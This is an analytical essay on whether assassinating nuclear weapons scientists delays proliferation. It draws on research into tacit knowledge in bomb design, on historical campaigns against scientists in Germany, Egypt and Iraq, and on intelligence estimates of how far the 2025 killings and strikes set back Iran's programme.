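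When Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory that designed the American bombs, opened in 1943, most of the basic physics was in place, and some physicists thought little else remained to do. Eugene Wigner warned Edward Teller not to join because he thought a bomb would be easy to put together once the material existed. The first plan for the laboratory provided for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, it had a technical staff of about 3,000, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had expected to be simple.

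This shows that knowing the physics was not enough, but the missing knowledge was not necessarily tacit. The physicists might just have needed explicit knowledge from metallurgy and engineering, fields they had not studied. MacKenzie and Spinardi admit this, and say that historians had not examined the wartime work with their question in mind.

They interviewed nearly fifty current or retired members of American weapons laboratories, about unclassified matters only. The designers used computer programs of 100,000 to a million lines but did not fully trust them. One said the programs explained 95% of the physics at best and sometimes only half. Deciding when to trust a program's results took judgement, which new designers learned by working beside older ones and by having their proposals criticised, sometimes to the point of tears. The interviewees thought a newcomer needed five years to become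 useful and perhaps ten to train fully. By one estimate, the United States had only about fifty good designers in the late 1980s.

One designer tried to put all this into a classified textbook and couldn't. This is only one anecdote, but he had the knowledge, the security clearance and the motive to do it. MacKenzie and Spinardi found a similar problem in the factories, where written specifications were never complete enough to guarantee an identical copy and workers learned to fill the gaps themselves.

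The designers had a reason to exaggerate how much their work depended on judgement. Governments were discussing a ban on nuclear tests, and if judgement came from testing, a ban would erode it. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that the few laboratory staff who favoured a ban also accepted the role of tacit knowledge, as did the computing specialists, who might have wanted to defend their programs. That is a fairly good answer, but a bigger problem is that almost everyone they interviewed had spent a career on compact, highly refined weapons with little margin for error. Simpler, bulkier designs allow more error, so Iran's specialists would probably need less than ten years of training if Iran settled for a crude device.

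### Why having the plans did not save much time

MacKenzie and Spinardi's dates for the first five nuclear powers suggest that documents were not enough to build the bomb. If they had been, the countries that had them should have built it much faster than the Americans did.

| Country | Start of programme | First test | Help with the weapon itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | No earlier programme to learn from |
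| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | Detailed description of an American bomb |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | More than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | None known |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | Very little |

The Soviets got their description from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British group at Los Alamos who was spying for Moscow. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, asked for 70 people and had to explain why he wanted so many, but he ended up needing many times that number. He later said that Fuchs's information had not substantially reduced the experimental work, though Khariton had an interest in crediting his own scientists.

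Britain had people as well as information. Its Los Alamos veterans wrote a manual from memory, hoping to avoid repeating the laborious American work. They still repeated much of it, and the weapon they tested differed from the one they had set out to copy. Later, China reportedly gave Pakistan a design that had already worked in a test, and Pakistan still needed several years to master it.

These cases support the claim that plans are not enough, but they are weaker evidence about why. France had no known help with its design and took five years. Britain also took five, even though it had more than twenty people who had worked on the first atomic bombs. If personal experience were decisive, Britain should have been much faster. Every country in the table also had to produce its own nuclear material, and nobody knows how long the weapon work alone would have taken, so MacKenzie and Spinardi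 refuse to estimate it in years. They also concede that the first tests outside the United States all seem to have succeeded. If the builders had lacked essential skills, more of those tests would probably have failed.

Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, opened in 1952 with access to Los Alamos's documents, and its first two tests failed embarrassingly. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013), an article in the CIA's journal, Dennis cites this as an example of how little documents help. But Livermore had deliberately tried something new, so its failures are weaker evidence of whether a team could have copied an existing design.

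MacKenzie and Spinardi's conclusion is more modest than the word "uninvention" suggests. Unlike the first designers, anyone starting again would know that the bomb works. The civil nuclear industry and conventional arms makers would have preserved many related skills. In a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, the two sociologists add that people prepared to take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly. They compare the need for tacit knowledge to friction, which slows a programme. Dennis largely agrees. He thinks a programme without tacit knowledge will probably fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer, but will not stop.

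Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, argues that for disarmament to last, a state has to unravel its materials, institutions and skills together, so losing the skills alone would not be enough. But someone killing scientists may want only a delay, and the difficulty of replacing lost skills does cause delay.

It is uncertain how much the need for tacit knowledge still slows weapons programmes in 2026, because tacit knowledge often stops being tacit. Dennis gives the example of a standard method for copying DNA, which at first depended on one technician with "golden hands" in each laboratory and is now done by a machine that laboratories buy. MacKenzie and Spinardi saw the same thing happening with computers and laboratory equipment. They cited Iraq as a case where buying equipment had not been enough, since in 1991 its well-funded programme still had too few skilled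 people and had not produced a bomb. But that was 35 years ago, and equipment that can be bought may now do more of the work.

### Three beginners, and a material nobody could make

An American experiment of the 1960s seems to contradict the sociologists. The laboratory at Livermore tested whether the "Nth country", meaning whichever country tried next, could design a bomb without access to secrets. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), it hired three physicists who had recently finished their doctorates and had little or no experience of nuclear physics. They worked from May 1964 to April 1967. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified documents, reports that they produced a "credible" design using only open sources. The experimenters concluded that a government with limited resources could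 do the same.

So beginners can recover at least one part of the work, a plausible first design on paper, in about three years without a teacher. Iran's surviving specialists would presumably need less time. It is therefore hard to believe that killing a dozen people could remove the basic design knowledge from a country with Iran's universities.

The experiment stopped at a paper design. Wellerstein points out in *Weekly Document 8 Reexamining the Nth Country Experiment 1967* (2012) that the three physicists did not build a bomb. They produced no nuclear material and made no parts. Outsiders also cannot easily judge how good the design was. The National Security Archive's *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's...* (2003) describes a heavily censored summary report, from which the US Energy Department had removed the specific conclusions about whether the design was practicable.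 The experiment conflicts with MacKenzie and Spinardi less than it first appears to, because most of the difficulties in their histories came when people tried to make things, which the three physicists never had to do.

In the 2000s, the United States had trouble making a classified material it had made before, code-named Fogbank, which it needed to refurbish the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. Officials had kept few records of how they made Fogbank in the 1980s, and almost all the staff who knew had retired or left, according to a passage from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, that Fox News quotes in *Nuclear warhead upgrade delayed government labs forgot how to make parts*. The GAO found in March 2009 that the first refurbished warhead had been delayed from September 2007 to September 2008. The government spent $69 million on the production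 problems.

Fogbank is imperfect evidence that weapons knowledge exists in people, though it is often cited as proof. Records were missing too, and better ones might have prevented much of the trouble. The Arms Control Association also cites an unrealistic timetable, disagreements over safety procedures and poor oversight as causes of the delay, and the GAO says that officials had a plan for dealing with exactly this risk but failed to carry it out. The first warhead was only a year late. Iran has less money and would be working under threat of attack, so it might take considerably longer to recover from a similar loss, but Fogbank doesn't suggest that such losses are permanent.

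### Knowledge or management?

The mismanagement of Fogbank fits a rival explanation by the political scientist Jacques Hymans, who argues that a programme's speed depends more on management than on knowledge. Some of the history that MacKenzie, Spinardi and Dennis tell supports him. In Dennis's account, American work on the bomb achieved little under its first government committee but accelerated after June 1940, when Vannevar Bush began organising wartime research. The country had largely the same physicists before and after, so their skill cannot explain the change. Hymans's argument could also help explain Britain's slow progress. Other parts of the British state had different priorities and obstructed the release of skilled staff, so the programme's Los Alamos veterans may have helped less than they should have.

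Management cannot be the whole explanation either. Stalin gave the Soviet project very high priority, and its scientists still had to redo calculations and experiments that the Americans had already done. The two explanations also overlap, because much of a good manager's job is bringing the right specialists together and keeping them there long enough to learn from one another.

The two accounts do differ about which deaths would do the most damage. If Hymans is right, losing an official who could win staff and money for the scientists and keep politicians from interfering should set Iran back, while losing a technical specialist would do less damage than Israel hoped. On MacKenzie and Spinardi's view, the worst loss would be a specialist whose skill nobody else had learned. Several of the victims were both managers and specialists, so it is hard to use their deaths to decide between the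 two views.

### When a loss matters most

How much a scientist's death sets back a weapons programme also depends on when it happens, as Wellerstein's thought experiment about the Manhattan Project suggests. He thinks the worst time would have been the summer of 1944, when Los Alamos had to reorganise its entire programme after a major technical setback. He guesses that losing its leading figures then would have added many months. MacKenzie and Spinardi recount that colleagues had to persuade Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, not to resign during that crisis.

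The effect of a killing also depends on the victim's place in the organisation. Wellerstein distinguishes between projects in which everyone depends on one centre, projects with several hubs, and projects in which people are linked in so many ways that no single loss does much damage. He suspects that most large weapons projects have several hubs. If so, killing the person at a hub could disrupt even an organisation with thousands of staff, and counting Iran's surviving scientists would not be enough to judge the damage. In 2012 he wrote that he had no idea whether the Iranians killed by then had been hubs.

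Fakhrizadeh, killed in 2020, was probably one. The June 2025 killings are harder to classify. If American intelligence was right that Iran was not building a weapon, Israel struck during a lull, when a programme has the most time to find and train successors. The loss would then be less serious than if the same people had died during a rush to build a bomb.

But Israel also killed people who might have replaced one another, such as Shahriari's three former co-authors. The Institute for Science and International Security thinks that Iran could manage its earlier losses in the long run but may find it far harder to recover from these killings. The president of Shahid Beheshti University, which lost five scientists, said that filling the gap would take time but was possible. Both could be right, and Iran may not find out what it has lost until it tries to build a weapon and reaches the difficult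 steps.

### What Iran wrote down, and whom it taught

Iran's weapons scientists had thought about this problem long before anyone started killing them. At the Amad leaders' meetings in 2003, Alimohammadi and Tehranchi both wanted full records, and Tehranchi called for a policy of documenting everything they had done. Alimohammadi also pleaded to keep the good staff. MacKenzie and Spinardi would have advised roughly the same two measures.

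The records were extensive. Al Majalla reports that Mossad took 110,000 documents from a Tehran warehouse in a single night in January 2018. The theft probably damaged Iran's secrecy more than its knowledge, because Iran still had at least one copy of the archive, which Israel destroyed in 2025. Iran also had seven years after the theft to make and hide more copies. Whether it did is not publicly known, but it would have been an obvious precaution.

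Keeping records also put people at risk, though. The stolen papers named people involved in the work, including five men whom Israel killed in June 2025. Israeli intelligence may well have known about all five already, but the archive would at least have confirmed their roles.

A good archive can preserve measurements, calculations, drawings and the reasons a committee gave for its decisions. If the staff were honest, it can also show which approaches failed. These records can save a lot of time. The British had to repeat experiments after the war partly because the detailed results had stayed in America. An Iranian team with a surviving copy of the archive could avoid repeating some experiments.

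An archive is much worse at preserving what people never thought to write down, such as which results they privately distrusted or how a workshop got round a gap in the instructions. Readers with the same technical background can often work out these missing details, especially if they can ask someone who was there. Nine of the eleven men on Israel's list had worked on Amad, so killing them made any surviving copy of the archive less useful, even if every page is intact.

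Old computer programs have a similar weakness. The American laboratories stopped testing for about three years from 1958, and some senior staff left. Designers from that time told MacKenzie and Spinardi that people, especially the younger ones, began to trust the programs too readily. When testing resumed, one test showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated how ageing affected their weapons. Young Iranian specialists who inherited their teachers' software might become overconfident in the same way, and they would have no tests to correct them.

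Whether their successors have inherited more than software depends on what the dead men taught. Most were professors, and the Institute for Science and International Security notes that Abbasi-Davani and Tehranchi supervised many theses. Abbasi-Davani said in April 2025 that nuclear knowledge was spread across universities and research bodies throughout Iran. That is probably true of reactor physics and enrichment, but less likely to be true of weaponization, because professors could openly teach only what had an innocent explanation. In the 2003 meetings, Alimohammadi warned that some of the research had no such explanation and had to stay hidden. Students could have learned related science in class, but they would have had to join the secret project to learn how it worked. The number who joined therefore matters more than the number who graduated, and no public source gives that figure.

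Foreign teachers are another possible source of skill. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan 2007) finds that successful nuclear states almost never recruit foreigners for important work. They usually send their first generation of scientists abroad to train and then bring them home. Iran largely fits this pattern, and by 2003 Russia had trained hundreds of Iranians at its reactor sites. But according to the Institute for Science and International Security, a former Soviet weapons expert also lived in Iran from 1996 to 2002 and helped with the Amad work. One of the people he trained, Saeed Borji, went on to teach at a university and work at SPND before Israel killed him in 2025. Borji had plenty of opportunity to pass on what he learned, but whether he did is unknown.

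Iranians have also solved technical problems without a teacher. Carrigan writes that Iran had everything it needed to make centrifuges, but many of them destroyed themselves when they ran. Engineers eventually traced the fault to a small mistake in how technicians handled the parts. She estimates that Iran lost some machines and probably a few weeks. This supports the view that Iran can recover, but centrifuges are a favourable case because engineers can run hundreds of them and see at once which ones break. A secret weapons project has fewer chances to learn from failures, and Iran has never carried out a nuclear test.

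Iran has never finished a weapon, so some of the skills that MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviewees described never existed there for Israel to destroy. Iran was already losing the expertise it did have as people retired, and the killings sped up that loss. Twenty-two years passed between the end of the Amad Plan and the June 2025 war, and although some work continued, each year left fewer people who had taken part in the organised effort. Al Majalla argues that real uninvention would require a generation to pass without teaching its successors, and that Israel has not achieved this. An engineer who joined Amad at 25 and was there when it closed in 2003 would now be in his late forties or early fifties, with perhaps fifteen years left to teach.

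## Did killing weapons scientists work elsewhere?

States have also attacked weapons scientists outside Iran. Several of the programmes those scientists worked for ended decades ago, so it is easier to see how the programmes turned out. The fullest list, compiled by Georgia Tech political scientists Jenna Jordan and Rachel Whitlark, has nearly 100 cases, not all of them killings.

According to an article by Jordan and Whitlark on the Georgia Tech website, at least four states have targeted scientists in nine national nuclear programmes. The United States and Israel have allegedly carried out the most attacks, and Britain and the Soviet Union have carried out others. Since 1950, the scientists targeted most often have worked for Egypt, Iran and Iraq. Jordan and Whitlark conclude that removing experts may delay a programme but probably won't destroy it, and could make a country want nuclear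 weapons more.

That conclusion is hard to check, because they do not seem to have published the study behind it. Jordan was presenting the work by March 2022, and her CV of February 2026 still lists it as in progress. Georgia Tech's *Rachel Whitlark*, a staff page from the same month, lists nothing newer on the subject than their June 2025 article. An earlier version of the project had 48 cases, but the number of attacks does not show whether they worked. NDISC's *Seminar Series Targeting the Talent*, from a security studies centre at the University of Notre Dame, quotes Whitlark's remark that 48 killings isn't many if the strategy works and is a lot if it doesn't.

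Even the full list might not settle the question. Some of the cases are captures at the end of the Second World War, when Allied and Soviet forces wanted German scientists for their own programmes, and these provide little evidence about the effect of killing people. The article also reports that ten scientists from Iran's programme were killed between 2007 and the June 2025 war, while other published counts give five or six, so the dataset may include cases that others doubt.

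A bigger difficulty is that states usually attack scientists when they are already using other means against the same programme, such as sanctions or sabotage. If the programme then fails, any of these could be the reason. Studying single cases closely is a better way to separate the causes, although few cases are well documented.

### Heisenberg and the German bomb

In the autumn of 1942 Victor Weisskopf and Hans Bethe, émigré physicists in the United States, worried that Werner Heisenberg was working on a bomb for Hitler. Weisskopf wrote to Oppenheimer proposing to kidnap Heisenberg in Switzerland. Officials ignored the idea for over a year. Tobey recounts that it revived after the Danish physicist Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 with a sketch from Heisenberg. The sketch most likely showed a reactor, but Bohr convinced General Groves that it was evidence of a bomb programme,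 despite Oppenheimer's formal assurance that it did not show a workable weapon.

By February 1944 officers of the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the wartime American intelligence agency, were planning to seize Heisenberg in Switzerland, parachute with him into the Mediterranean and meet a submarine. They would kill him if the Germans were about to catch them. They dropped this plan because they could not find him. In December the OSS sent Moe Berg, a former baseball catcher, to Zurich with a pistol in his pocket to hear Heisenberg lecture. In Tobey's account, Berg was to kill Heisenberg if he gave evidence that a German bomb was nearly finished. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History describes a much lower threshold, any indication that the Germans were working on one. Heisenberg gave no such sign, and at a dinner later that week he lamented that Germany was losing the war,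 so Berg let him live.

By then there was very little to stop. Mark Walker, a historian of the German project, writes that the army decided in late 1941 that the research could not affect the war's outcome and handed it to a civilian agency. The scientists carried on but never separated uranium isotopes or built a working reactor. In *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, a review of Walker's book, Reed (2025) attributes this failure partly to poor coordination, low priority, scarce resources, infighting and Allied operations, and thinks a German bomb was always a remote chance.

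The Americans had good evidence of this before Berg went to Zurich. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes the physicist Samuel Goudsmit, who investigated German nuclear research for the Allies. He wrote that documents found in Strasbourg in November 1944 had proved Germany had no atomic weapons and was far behind even on reactors. Bethe said in 1993 that kidnapping had made some sense when he and Weisskopf suggested it, but none by 1944.

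If Berg had fired, the German project would almost certainly have failed anyway, and people might now cite the shooting as proof that killing scientists works.

Killing Heisenberg in early 1942 might have had more effect. That year he told political leaders that Germany had to continue its research because the Americans were probably working on the same problem, and Albert Speer, the armaments minister, then gave the research strong support. Even so, Germany did not get close to a bomb, and it did not invest heavily in factories and a weapons laboratory as the Americans did. Several Manhattan Project scientists knew Heisenberg or had studied under him, but Tobey thinks they still overestimated his role. Intelligence officers who have never met their targets could easily make the same mistake.

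### German engineers in Egypt

Israel's campaign in Egypt is the most promising case for the tactic. Egypt wanted ballistic missiles but had few people who could design them, so in 1960 it brought in West German specialists. Three of them, Eugen Sänger, Wolfgang Pilz and Paul Goercke, also held key management posts, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Egypt Missile Overview*. Egypt test-flew its first missiles in July 1962 and planned to build 900 by 1970.

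The missiles surprised Mossad, which responded with a campaign mostly in Europe. Tobey writes that in 1962 it killed Heinz Krug, the head of a German company that helped Egypt buy what it needed, and tried to kill Hans Kleinwächter, an electronics expert. *Stopping the Development of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Oren, 2022) describes the rest of the campaign from a 1982 internal Mossad study, later declassified. Agents read the engineers' mail, had explosives mailed to them and planted newspaper stories. The explosives sometimes wounded secretaries or laboratory assistants instead. Israel also tried to get engineers to leave by arranging job offers for them back home.

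The campaign appears to have succeeded. NTI reports that Israeli covert and diplomatic pressure had ended the German scientists' participation by mid-1965. None of the missiles entered service, and Egypt cancelled the programme's funding in 1967.

But the missiles had serious problems while the Germans were still there. NTI blames guidance problems that Egypt could not solve, and the Wisconsin Project's *Egypt’s Missile Efforts Succeed with Help from North Korea* also cites widespread mismanagement. The Germans might have fixed the guidance with a few more years, and Mossad may have picked Kleinwächter partly because of his skill in electronics, but the programme was not obviously close to success.

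It is also unclear how much the violence had to do with the Germans leaving, since it evidently did not frighten everyone away. About 60 West German aircraft technicians had recently arrived to work on the rockets as of January 1965, at least two years after Krug's death, according to JTA's *Aircraft Officials in Germany Confirm Sending More Experts to Egypt* (1965).

The largest departures came while West Germany was establishing diplomatic relations with Israel, when at least 80 Germans went home in five months. JTA's *German Scientists Reported Leaving Cairo Worked on Rockets* gives three reasons: low morale because of the quarrel between Egypt and West Germany, Egypt's shortage of hard currency for their salaries, and money from the German government and industry to tempt them back. It does not list fear of Mossad, though these were reports from Cairo, and frightened engineers may have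 preferred to talk about their pay. Still, the timing fits the diplomatic and financial explanation better than it fits fear of the bombs.

The effects of Israeli and West German pressure are hard to separate, because the attacks may have made the West German government keener to bring its citizens home. Owen Sirrs, who wrote a history of Egypt's missile programme, credits both Israeli coercion and West German repatriation, according to a review in Middle East Quarterly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Missile Programs* mentions only the West German decision, which it dates to 1966.

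Mossad's own historians were not sure the campaign had been worthwhile. It was very expensive, and it took people away from spying on Egypt, Syria and Jordan. It also produced 30,000 pages of photographed documents in several weeks, and analysts struggled to get through them. An agency has reason to think well of its past operations, so its doubts deserve some weight.

Egypt had not trained people who could take over from the Germans. JTA's *Egypt Loses All Major German Missile Experts Seeks to Replace Them* reports that President Nasser was still looking for other Germans after Pilz, the last senior one, refused to renew his contract. Egypt took the old rockets out of storage in 1971 and refurbished them, but they remained very limited. It got usable missiles in 1973, when it acquired Scuds from the Soviet Union. A country that wants nuclear weapons can't count on getting them from another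 state, since no state is known to have sold one.

### Two deaths connected with Iraq

On 14 June 1980 someone beat Yahya El-Mashad to death in a Paris hotel room. El-Mashad was an Egyptian engineer who, according to Tobey, led Iraq's nuclear programme. The police never identified the killer. Jordan and Whitlark describe another attack that year, in which Mossad allegedly bombed the home and firm of Mario Fiorelli, an Italian engineer, as a warning to Europeans helping Iraq.

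Neither attack stopped the programme. Israel destroyed Iraq's main reactor in an air raid in June 1981, and would have had much less reason to do so if El-Mashad's death had crippled the work. His death may have caused some delay in the year before the raid, but the raid makes this almost impossible to measure. Iraq then turned to enriching uranium in secret.

The shortage of skilled people that MacKenzie and Spinardi saw in Iraq in 1991 would have made an experienced engineer harder to replace. But one man's death cannot explain a shortage that lasted a decade, and Iraq had the time and money to train others.

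Gerald Bull was a Canadian engineer and expert in long-range artillery who reportedly advised both Iran and Iraq. In March 1990 a gunman shot him outside his flat in Brussels. The authorities ruled out robbery because he still had $20,000 in his pocket. Bull had been designing an enormous gun for Iraq, which never finished it.

Bull's death could be why the project ended, since the gun was his own idea and few people had his experience. But British customs officers seized parts of the barrel within weeks, and Iraq's invasion of Kuwait that August led to an embargo and a war that Iraq lost. Any of these might have ended the project even if Bull had lived. Nobody has established who killed him, so it is not certain that the killing was meant to stop weapons proliferation.

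### Foreigners who could leave

Egypt was vulnerable largely because its experts were foreigners. A foreign engineer on a contract can go home if he decides the job is too dangerous or gets a better offer. He takes his knowledge with him, and an employer who hired him for lack of local experts has nobody to replace him. Scientists working for their own country can't leave as easily. Leaving may mean exile and danger for their relatives, and their government can guard them or forbid them to travel. They have also usually spent years teaching people who could succeed them.

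Almost all the scientists killed in Iran were Iranians, and most were professors. The only foreigner known to have played an important part in the Amad work, the former Soviet weapons expert, had trained Iranians before he left by 2002. So even if the Egyptian campaign succeeded, it is a poor guide to what killing Iranian scientists would achieve.

Nationality does not fully explain the difference between Egypt and Iraq, because El-Mashad was a foreigner too and Iraq carried on without him. Egypt lost nearly its whole group of experts in a short time, while Iraq lost one man. The June 2025 strikes were closer to the Egyptian case in that they removed many specialists at once. But Egypt's Germans had a government that wanted them home and could help pay for their return. No outside government had that kind of influence over the surviving Iranian scientists.

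The effect of killing scientists also depends on whether a programme is short of expertise. Egypt could not design a missile without hired experts. Germany had expertise in Heisenberg, whom Oppenheimer in 1944 considered essentially unique in German physics, but lacked the industrial effort to make use of him.

### Paying scientists instead

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the United States and other countries tried a larger version of what West Germany had done with its engineers. Thousands of nuclear scientists, engineers and technicians faced unemployment, and American officials feared that some would work for governments or groups that wanted weapons of mass destruction. Agahi describes programmes that paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research. The scientists kept their knowledge but had less reason to sell it. One of the main programmes was the International Science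 and Technology Center, which several governments set up in 1992.

It is hard to tell how well these programmes worked, because that depends on how many scientists would otherwise have taken jobs abroad. There was at least one serious failure, since the former Soviet expert who helped the Amad Plan was in Iran while the programmes were running. One such case among thousands of scientists would be a good record, but there may be other, undiscovered cases. Many of the scientists who stayed might also have done so without the money. To find out what the grants achieved, researchers would need to compare scientists who received them with similar ones who did not, and they would still have to rely on what the scientists told them about foreign offers.

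Paying scientists has a practical advantage over killing them, since the payer can support a whole institute, including its technicians, without working out which dozen people matter most. But the scientists' own government has to agree. Russia could no longer pay many of its specialists properly and allowed foreigners to help. Iran's government still wants the skills of its surviving scientists and is unlikely to let the United States pay them to do something else without a wider agreement on its nuclear programme.

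## How long did the killings delay Iran?

Nobody has measured how long the killings delayed Iran, because something else was always slowing the programme too. When the first scientists died in 2010, engineers at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant, were also dealing with Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked centrifuges and that most outside experts attribute to the United States and Israel. Sanctions were making equipment harder to buy. In June 2025 American and Israeli aircraft bombed the enrichment plants during the same twelve days in which the scientists died. Those strikes knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges, according to an analysis reported in Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). Even if inspectors were still in the country, it would be hard to distinguish the effect of losing eleven or even nineteen people from the effect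 of that damage.

Iran's leaders also slowed and sped up the nuclear program themselves. They accepted limits on enrichment in 2015, then went far beyond those limits after Trump abandoned the agreement, eventually enriching uranium to 60%. These decisions probably changed how close Iran was to a bomb more than the death of any single scientist did.

The first official estimates of how long the June 2025 attacks delayed Iran ranged from months to decades. Croucher (2026), in *Iran's real fortification at Pickaxe Mountain is doubt*, recounts that three days after Trump declared the enrichment sites obliterated, a leaked assessment by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency put the setback at a few months. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, said years, and Trump said decades. A week later, the Pentagon's spokesman gave an estimate of one to two years. The Arms Control Association's *Israel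 and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* reports that Israel's Atomic Energy Commission said "many years".

Some of this was politics, but the speakers were also answering different questions, as CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran's Nuclear Program* pointed out two weeks after the American raids. When Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, said "years", she was talking about rebuilding the facilities at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. That could take much longer than building one bomb, because a state that already has uranium enriched to 60% can make a single weapon without rebuilding all of them. The more useful figure for judging the killings is how long Iran would need to build one weapon after its leaders gave the order.

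### Why losing six months of work may not cost six months

Even that figure is not proportional to the loss of expertise. A programme can produce fissile material and work on the weapon at the same time, and the bomb is ready only when both are done. If the material takes longer, weaponization has slack, which is the time it can slip without delaying the whole project.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country is 12 months from having enough fissile material for a bomb and weaponization needs 8 months, so weaponization has 4 months of slack. If an attacker kills a specialist and replacing his work adds 6 months, weaponization will take 14 months and the bomb will be 2 months late. If the country already had the material, there would be no slack, and the same death would delay the bomb by the full 6 months.

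| Illustrative case | Material ready after | Weaponization ready, before and after the loss | Bomb ready, before and after the loss | Delay from the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material a year away | 12 months | 8, then 14 months | 12, then 14 months | 2 months |
| Material in hand | 0 months | 8, then 14 months | 8, then 14 months | 6 months |
| Bombing has put the material 20 months away | 20 months | 8, then 14 months | 20, then 20 months | None |

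If the material takes *M* months, weaponization takes *W* and the loss adds *L* to weaponization, the delay is max(*M*, *W* + *L*) − max(*M*, *W*). This formula treats the two tasks as fully separate, but the last steps of weaponization have to wait for the material, so the real slack is smaller than the table implies.

By American estimates, Iran was only a week or two from having the material for a bomb in early June 2025, which put it close to the second row. Losing weapons specialists should therefore have delayed the bomb by almost as long as it delayed the weapons work. The bombing of the enrichment plants then moved Iran towards the third row within days, and may have made some of that loss irrelevant.

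Mark Fitzpatrick, a former American diplomat who specialised in non-proliferation, told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Arab News, that bombing facilities and killing people together would set Iran back further than doing either alone. That need not be true, because in the third row killing the specialist adds no delay beyond what the bombing has already caused. The killings would then matter only if the bombers had missed a quick route to the material that Iran could still use.

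The IAEA estimates that Iran still has about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for nine or ten weapons if enriched further. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reports that American intelligence agencies believe Iranian personnel can still reach the part stored at Isfahan through a narrow access point. Croucher adds that Israel and the United States think Iran has moved thousands of centrifuges to Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex near Natanz. It isn't public whether those centrifuges work or how soon Iran could install them. If Iran could install them soon, the missing specialists matter a great deal.

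### From 2010 to 2020

For the killings of 2010 to 2012, the main public record is the IAEA's regular count of Iran's centrifuges and enriched uranium. Both were higher at the end of 2012 than at the start of 2010, and Iran had also begun enriching to 20%. Enrichment therefore grew despite the four deaths. It might have grown faster without them, but we cannot tell from the counts by how much. Stuxnet is a more likely cause of any lost production because it attacked the centrifuges directly.

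The counts also leave out the part of the programme that the killings would have affected most. Of the four men killed, only Ahmadi Roshan, who researched gas separation, clearly worked on something close to enrichment. Alimohammadi and Shahriari had been leaders of the Amad Plan, so their deaths would have mainly harmed weaponization work, which inspectors had no way to count. There may have been little of that work left to harm, because the IAEA reported in its 2015 assessment that it had no credible indications of weapons-related activity in Iran after 2009, and the first of these killings was in January 2010. Iran also had no uranium enriched above 20% at the time, so a weapons team would have had some time to replace a lost colleague while it waited for material.

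Even the Institute for Science and International Security, which takes the effect of the later killings very seriously, regards the attacks before June 2025 as manageable for Iran in the long term. Joshua Zarka, Israel's ambassador to France, however, told the Associated Press that Iran would have had a bomb long ago without its repeated setbacks, each of which had "postponed a little bit the program". His claim holds only if Iran's leaders were trying to get a bomb in those years, which American intelligence agencies do not believe. He was also counting sabotage of every kind, and did not say how much of the delay came from the killings.

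Analysts have said little about how long Fakhrizadeh's death in 2020 delayed Iran, though the delay should be easier to estimate in his case because he was one man, killed when nobody was bombing Iran's nuclear sites. Lova Rinel of the Foundation for Strategic Research, a Paris think tank, told the Associated Press in 2025 that the killing had delayed the programme, without saying for how long, but that Iran still had a programme, "so it doesn't work". That is a stricter test than Israel would set for itself, since a state that wants only a delay can count one as a success.

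Iran's technical work shows no obvious gap after Fakhrizadeh's killing. Iran's parliament soon passed a law requiring more enrichment, and Agahi treats the expansion as evidence that killing him had not removed Iran's nuclear knowledge. This is weak evidence because his organisation, SPND, did not run the enrichment plants. The weapons-related research that the CIA detected at SPND from 2023 onwards is more relevant, and suggests that the organisation could still function three years after its founder's death. Nicole Grajewski, an assistant professor at Sciences Po in Paris, told Salem and Shalev that experts believe Iran had run tests and computer models that would help it to build a weapon later. She gave no dates, and Iran may have done some of that work under Fakhrizadeh.

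Iran's enrichment after his death also shortened the time it needed to produce material for a bomb, so the wait for material could no longer hide a delay that his loss might have caused. If SPND had still lacked something only he could supply, the gap should have become more obvious by 2025. Yet US agencies then thought Iran could build a bomb within months. They may have overlooked a problem, but the simplest explanation is that his successors had learned enough in four and a half years to take over his work.

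### The American estimates for 2025 and 2026

The most useful public figures come from a Reuters report of 4 May 2026 by Slattery, Landay and Banco, who spoke to three people familiar with the US assessments. Before the June 2025 war, American agencies had concluded that Iran could probably produce enough bomb-grade uranium and build a weapon in about three to six months. After the war, they raised the estimate to about nine months to a year.

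Iran Watch's summary of the same report, *US Intelligence Indicates Limited New Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program, Sources Say* (2026), gives a different pre-war figure of nine months, which would mean that the war had delayed Iran very little. This seems to be a mistake. The full text gives three to six months, as does the copy Ynet published as *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*. Both give nine months only as the lower end of the post-war range.

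Subtracting the old range from the new one gives a delay of three to nine months, or six months between the midpoints. This is the agencies' estimate for everything that happened in June 2025, including the bombing of three enrichment plants, so it is also an upper limit on the delay caused by the killings, provided the agencies took full account of them, which they may not have. Slattery and colleagues mention the killings and the damage to Iran's air defences as reasons why Iran could be further from a bomb than the agencies estimate.

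By the time of the Reuters report, at least five more people connected with the programme had died, including SPND's chairman and its head of research. The American estimate had not changed. Their deaths may have made no difference, but the unchanged estimate is poor evidence for that.

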